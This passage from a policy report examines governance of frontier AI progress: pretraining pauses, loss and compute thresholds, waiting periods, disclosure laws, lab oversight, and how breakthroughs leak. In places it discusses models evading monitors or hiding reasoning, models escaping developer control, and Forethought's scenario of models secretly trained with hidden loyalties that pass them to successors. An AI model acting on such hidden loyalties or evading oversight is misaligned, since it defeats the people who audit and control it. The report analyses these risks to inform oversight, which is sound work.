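| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested. The scores suggest that a stronger base model behaves better after similar training. They don't show what happens when a developer greatly increases reinforcement learning on a weak base, which is the case he warns about. To test that, Anthropic would have to train a small and a large model to the same ability by different routes and audit both.

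But falling loss also carries a risk, because models can then do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of it. Kaplan concedes this but expects the AI systems used as monitors to improve as well.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track that speedup, the oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power.

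A test of finished models works for any kind of algorithm, so it could catch a breakthrough, but only after the model exists. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index, and the company's unreleased November model scores 186.3. A limit of 180 would have allowed Fable 5.2 and ruled out the November model, but Anthropic would have learned this only after it had trained the November model and could use it. The company could delete the model or lock it away, but it would still know how to make another.

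### What builds up behind a limit

A limit on training runs leaves researchers free to keep looking for better methods, and Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories would spend the time doing this. If efficiency tripled each year during a two-year limit, a laboratory's methods would be nine times as efficient when the limit ended. If AI doubled the pace of research, they would be 81 times as efficient. The laboratory could apply the whole gain in its next run, and a rival that stole the methods could use them sooner.

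If gw is right that OpenAI's loss fell steeply because of a two-year backlog of improvements, something like this has already happened there by accident. A loss limit would create the same conditions deliberately, so a policy meant to make progress more gradual could cause a jump.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit. They argue that gaining time now is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good, and that governments might extend the limit or relax it gradually. They prefer measures that also restrict research, partly because they think today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Their judgment seems reasonable if the limit is a first step, but a permanent limit would depend on nobody ever breaking it.

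### Six weeks without a large run

In November 2026, Anthropic paused pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay is a sequel to his September call for a slowdown, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

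The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its research, and its researchers still have their existing models.

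Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Modelers expect a much larger effect from this:

| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 37 days to superintelligence |
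| 60-day waiting period for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others from Lifland. A repeated wait has more effect than a single pause because it slows every round of improvement. But Gould and Bostock think the delay would still be much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, because research continues with a model only slightly worse.

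All these estimates rely on the same group's model, in which AI's contribution to research drives most of the progress. If large training runs matter more than they do in the model, six weeks without one would set Anthropic back by more than three days. Amodei's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, so slowing progress is only part of what the delay could achieve.

Whether a pause slows the search for algorithms depends on how the company uses the idle chips. For example, 100,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks, enough for 3,600 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each. If a company paused its flagship run and gave the chips to its algorithm researchers, their work could speed up. If it gave them to customers or safety researchers instead, the search would go no faster than before.

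A long pause would also keep researchers from discovering advantages that appear only in larger training runs, as the transformer's full advantage did. It would do little to keep them from discovering an algorithm that works well at small scale, which is the kind a small team could use.

### The same tools in three different futures

If Byrnes is right about a sudden breakthrough, almost none of these tools would help. His estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the American ones. A system that doesn't learn by predicting text would have no pretraining loss to report, and a team that has never done a large run would have none to pause. A loss limit might even make his scenario more likely. Alexander thinks companies now lack a reason to try a new approach, and a limit would give them one.

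The outlook is much better if his critic is right that the first working version would be very inefficient. If training it took a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime (3 × 10²³ FLOP), the run would use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed all three legal thresholds. Regulators would then have perhaps a year or two, until developers made the method more efficient, to write rules that fit it.

These tools work best if progress is gradual. Regulators could lower compute thresholds on a schedule, and a loss limit would respond to small improvements as well as large ones. Regulators would need to test finished models to cover reinforcement learning. If AI were doing less of the research than the AI Futures Project's model assumes, pausing large training runs would delay progress by more than the project estimates.

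If AI researchers made a burst of advances, a laboratory's models might become far more capable while its training runs hardly grew. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 6.3 months. To change the EU threshold, the Commission has to draft the change and then give the European Parliament and the national governments at least three months to object. A loss limit would respond faster, but it would not stop the AI researchers from making discoveries. Aguirre's way of counting would catch some of these models. He adds the computing behind any AI output that went into a model, so a small model designed by a large one would have the large one's total added to its own. But AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and if Claude's training compute were counted for every program it helped write, even trivial models could exceed the threshold.

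Restricting the research itself would do more to slow a burst. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

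## Who would know, who could decide, and how long one laboratory could stay ahead

Suppose researchers at a large AI company discover a method that makes training 100 times as efficient. They confirm it on small models within a week, and two months later they have a model that does AI research better than any model on sale. The company lets its staff use the model and says nothing publicly.

The company doesn't have to tell anyone on the day of the discovery, because laws on advanced AI cover models, not ideas. Its duties begin when it uses the idea in a large training run.

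### What outsiders would learn about an unreleased model

California has the most specific rule. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

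The summaries therefore cover only danger, so a company that honestly judged its new model to be safe could leave out the new method and how much faster its research had become. The report could also come late. In the earlier example of a burst with r at 1.2, software efficiency doubles three times in 2.7 months, so the company's software could be eight times as efficient before its first quarterly summary was due.

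The public would not see the summary. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law expressly allows state officials to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the governor or the federal government, but that passage doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

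The public does get to see a company's procedures. The safety framework that a large developer publishes must cover extensive internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, so a model that did excellent research without causing harm would not trigger a report. All these duties apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the new method might let the company stay below that threshold.

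An employee could warn the authorities instead. California forbids developers to punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but the protection covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. That may leave out the researcher who made the discovery. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but the final law does not.

European regulators get some information directly from developers, who must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the EU's compute threshold and must be able to give it technical documentation. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with California's reliance on published reports.

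Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act applies to a model that a company never sells. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its introductory text also excludes a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, if those processes are not essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. The company in the example could argue that a model that only designs other models is part of development. The Commission could answer that a model thousands of employees use every day has left the research stage, or that it is essential to the products it helps build. The latter argument seems stronger once the company sells something the model designed, but the breakthrough may be months old by then.

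The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers unreleased models more clearly. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI in general. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training as well as deployment
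- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three

The outside auditor could therefore learn about a breakthrough before any customer did. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord creates no new legal duty to tell the government. The six signatories have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Safe Superintelligence and LeCun's AMI Labs, which are looking for approaches beyond today's LLMs, have not signed.

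| Rule | What it covers | Who learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | A state emergency office, in confidence | Every three months by default |
| EU AI Act | Models above the compute threshold, with a disputed exemption for research and internal use | The European Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold |
| White House Accord | Abilities and alignment in training and deployment | An outside auditor and the company's board | No date for the audit's results |

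### The companies' own checks

OpenAI now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for each, and the company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These reviews could catch a dangerous model early, but OpenAI's staff would be judging their own company's discovery.

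Anthropic waits 14 days after training ends before it uses a new model to improve later ones, but the wait doesn't stop researchers from using the new algorithm in another training run. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. An outside evaluator would also struggle to use the time well, since METR needed eleven weeks to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

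Evaluators who already work inside a company could move faster. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such "embedded" evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in its pilot. Sam Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

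Access matters because companies otherwise decide what outsiders see. Amodei said in September that, however long Anthropic's safety reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. An embedded evaluator who talks to researchers every day would have a good chance of hearing about a hundredfold gain. An agreement with the company would largely determine whether the evaluator could then tell a government.

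### Who inside the company could stop it

A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive, but it may be forced to reverse the decision. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

OpenAI's safety committee has the narrower power to halt a model's release, under an agreement the company made with Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. It is unclear how much that power would help in the example, where the company doesn't release anything.

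OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A rival with a breakthrough could easily meet that two-year condition.

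But OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and how likely it was to succeed, and nobody outside could readily force it to keep the promise. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, which competition authorities might want to examine if the two largest American laboratories joined forces. And if Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can reach it first, so the promise no longer applies.

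### The end of the AGI clause

For years OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave an outside company a direct interest in whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. A 2023 agreement, reported a year later, defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. That definition was tied to investors' returns and would have been useless for recognizing a breakthrough in the laboratory.

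In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. Those rights also covered models meant only for internal use. Microsoft could therefore have claimed rights to a new algorithm, and OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early.

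The terms changed again in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its license to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

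OpenAI no longer has a financial reason to declare AGI early, nor does Microsoft to deny it. But ending the clause apparently also ended the panel, the only outside body with an agreed role in judging whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The April announcement doesn't mention research methods, so it's unclear whether Microsoft could still claim rights to a new algorithm or only to the products made with it.

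### What governments could do

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its disclosure law, about 1% of the $83 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The law doesn't authorize the state to stop the run. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient, though it accepts that the law makes companies answerable for their own commitments.

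The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those last powers work well against a product on sale in Europe, but there is nothing to withdraw if a company keeps its model on its own computers in the United States.

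The American federal government relies mainly on promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". In August, the White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published it.

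American officials can restrict ideas themselves under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets them keep a patent application secret if publication would endanger national security. But AI companies often keep training methods secret instead of patenting them, and officials can't use this power without a patent application.

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to slow the leading companies down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that states should remain free to pass stricter rules and that companies should stay liable for harm even if they obey the new law. The speed limit is the most relevant here because it would cover the new model while only the company's own researchers were using it.

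OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to support independent assessments and help companies slow down together. But in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The same article quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objecting to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

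### How an idea gets out

Rivals relying on ordinary progress would need 4.2 years, as calculated earlier, to make up a hundredfold gain. They would probably learn the method long before then.

A company can watch for anyone copying a finished model, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even in a compact format. Copying an algorithm would be harder to detect, since it may fit in a short message. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum early the previous year and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

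People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids departing employees to hand over confidential methods, but a researcher will remember which approach worked. Google DeepMind has tried to slow this by holding some staff in Britain to noncompete agreements of up to a year, according to Business Insider.

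The number of people who know makes a large difference. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of letting the idea out in any month. If 50 people know, the chance that it gets out within a year is

1 − 0.99^(50 × 12) ≈ 99.8%

If only five people know, the chance is about 45%. But five people can't easily build a large model, so the company would probably have to tell many more before using the method at full scale.

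Publication spreads an idea fastest. Google published the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the design. Laboratories are now more secretive, but even announcing progress can help rivals. Pachocki acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

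### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

The spread of reasoning models is a recent example of how long a lead can last. OpenAI kept the method behind them to itself for about ten months after building its prototype. On September 12, 2024, it released a preview of o1 and published charts of the gains from reinforcement learning, but it hid the model's full reasoning and most details of the training.

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1. DeepSeek published the model's weights and described its method, including approaches that had failed. Within days, graduate students at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30.

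It isn't clear how much the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's work. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI unveiled o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, which suggests that its discovery was partly independent. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately for R1, but said the web pages it trained on might have included text from OpenAI's models. Either way, o1 showed every laboratory that the approach was worth serious effort.

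DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 in four months when it released R1, but OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier. So a rival can copy the leader's last breakthrough within months and still be behind.

How far behind depends on how fast the leader is moving. At an ordinary rate of three times a year, efficiency improves by a factor of

3^(130 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.5

in 130 days. In the burst with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, it doubles five times in the same period, for a 32-fold gain. The same four-month delay that hardly matters during gradual progress could leave a rival hopelessly behind during a burst. This also makes theft more valuable, because a stolen method would save the rival far more work.

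DeepSeek's example may not fit a wholly new kind of algorithm. Reasoning models were made by adding a training stage to LLMs, which many companies already had. If a brain-like system needed years of unfamiliar groundwork, a competitor who heard only that it worked might take much longer to reproduce it. If the system were as simple as Byrnes expects, a few pages of notes might be enough for a competitor to reproduce it.

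### Who gains when an algorithm spreads

Greater efficiency helps small developers catch up, but it also helps large ones move ahead. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown called these the "access effect" and the "performance effect". The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has, so those with the most compute reach new abilities first.

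Suppose a leading company can use 10²⁷ FLOP for a model and a smaller one 10²⁵, and a certain dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ with the old methods. The leader then discovers a tenfold improvement:

| | Old methods | Only the leader has the new method | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effective compute | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| Smaller company's effective compute | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Leader's advantage | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |

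When the method spreads, the smaller company reaches the dangerous ability but is no closer to the leader than before. If the method works better at larger scale, the smaller company falls further behind. For example, a method that improves efficiency tenfold for the leader but only twofold for the smaller company would raise the leader's advantage from 100-fold to 500-fold, even after both had it.

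Pilz and his colleagues argue that the companies with the most compute will usually discover dangerous abilities first, so they and their governments can prepare before others have the same abilities. For example, a leading company whose model could find flaws in widely used software could fix them before criminals had a similar model. But governments can prepare only if the company tells them, and American companies have little legal obligation to do so. The argument also assumes that having the most compute still determines who comes first, but a small group could discover Byrnes's algorithm before the large companies hear about it.

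### What one group could do with a lead

On the more cautious of the earlier estimates, a company's training chips could run 140,000 copies of an AGI. If the company were alone in having AGI for 130 days, those copies, working without a break, would do about 50,000 years of work in that time (140,000 × 130 ÷ 365).

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would need far less cooperation. The OpenAI employees who forced Altman's return had similar power, because the company could not run without them. A laboratory that used AI to do its research could ignore its employees' threat to leave.

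Forethought's report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a laboratory could secretly train models to serve that person, and those models might pass the hidden loyalty on to the successors they built. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

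The danger from sole access depends most directly on the length of the lead, because sole access ends when rivals catch up. Hidden loyalties could last much longer than the lead. If a laboratory sold an army a model with a hidden loyalty during a four-month lead, the army might still be using it years after competitors had built something better.

The three researchers recommend that laboratories let several independent groups use their most powerful systems, train models to refuse to help with a coup, and have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Governments would need rules against using AI in ways that remove ordinary legal checks. These measures conflict with secrecy. If only five people know about a breakthrough, rivals are less likely to steal it, but hardly anyone could object if one of them misused it. Giving auditors and officials access makes a leak more likely, though a laboratory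 can let them use a model without revealing the algorithm behind it.

A technical lead also doesn't automatically bring political power. Governments control armies and can cut off a data center's electricity. The slow institutions that Kapoor and his colleagues emphasize would also limit how quickly anyone could put AI in charge of physical things. These checks are weakest when a government's leader and the leading laboratory work together. They also depend on somebody noticing in time, so confidential quarterly reports may be a poor safeguard.

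### A treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty intended to prevent such a breakthrough. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. People could keep using existing AI systems.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and let inspectors monitor it. Because better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits, the draft would also restrict research.

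The treaty would restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence and research that makes compliance harder to verify, such as methods for training one large model across many small clusters. An international body would maintain the list of restricted research. Governments would ban some of this work and allow the rest only under supervision. To find violations, they would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and share intelligence.

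Enforcing a treaty that bans the research would be much harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on paper and test a small version on a home computer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a vast secret program, even though such weapons need laboratories and production plants that AI research doesn't. Supporters can answer that a ban wouldn't have to catch every researcher, because it would end most funding, publication and recruitment, and isolated groups would make slower progress. This argument is fairly strong if the breakthrough requires thousands of experiments, but weak if it is a single simple idea.

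Restricting algorithmic research would also hold back useful science. A better optimizer helps train both models that predict protein shapes and models that might become AGI, and officials would have to decide which uses to allow before anyone knew what a method could do. The transformer's history suggests they would often guess wrong, since Google's researchers first presented it as an improvement in machine translation. MIRI acknowledges that its agreement would impose large burdens but considers them smaller than the risk of continuing the race.

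Limits on publication would also face legal challenges in the United States. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a mathematician challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program, and a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. In 1979, the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar information. A court might accept limits on a specific algorithm shown to be dangerous, but a broad ban on improving AI would be much harder to defend.

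Lifland nevertheless thinks some international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American pause alone would use up the lead before the work was finished. Lifland would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a deal, possibly modeled on MIRI's proposal.

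### If almost anyone could build it

Byrnes doubts that regulation could do much if he is right about how little compute AGI needs. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that once the new paradigm is known and developed, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could train a superintelligence. He thinks that knowing where the large data centers are would help governments only marginally, and that a rule against experimenting with small models and publishing the results is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

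He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could backfire by helping the researchers who want to replace LLMs. He expects regulators to accept these researchers' claims that their work is safer, because most of the researchers sincerely believe it.

MIRI's limits on chips would not stop the system he describes. Sixteen chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second could carry out his 2 × 10²² FLOP in

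2 × 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks

The treaty would require supervision of such a run, but inspectors would not be monitoring a cluster that small. They would have to learn about the run from an informer or from intelligence.

The limits would work much better if the first version were as inefficient as Byrnes's critic expects. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 300 times the threshold for the treaty's ban, and no one could hide the data center it needed. A treaty designed around large clusters is therefore worth more than Byrnes suggests, unless one is confident that his compute estimate is right.

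His figure of tens of thousands also applies only after the method is widely known. Before that, a handful of people may understand it, and what they decide to publish could matter more than any rule about computers. Governments could give researchers a confidential way to report a dangerous discovery, and journals could agree to hold back certain papers. But both measures depend on researchers recognizing what they have found, and Byrnes expects the method to look unimpressive until it is at most 30 person-years of work away from superintelligence.

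Physicists faced a similar decision in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb program.
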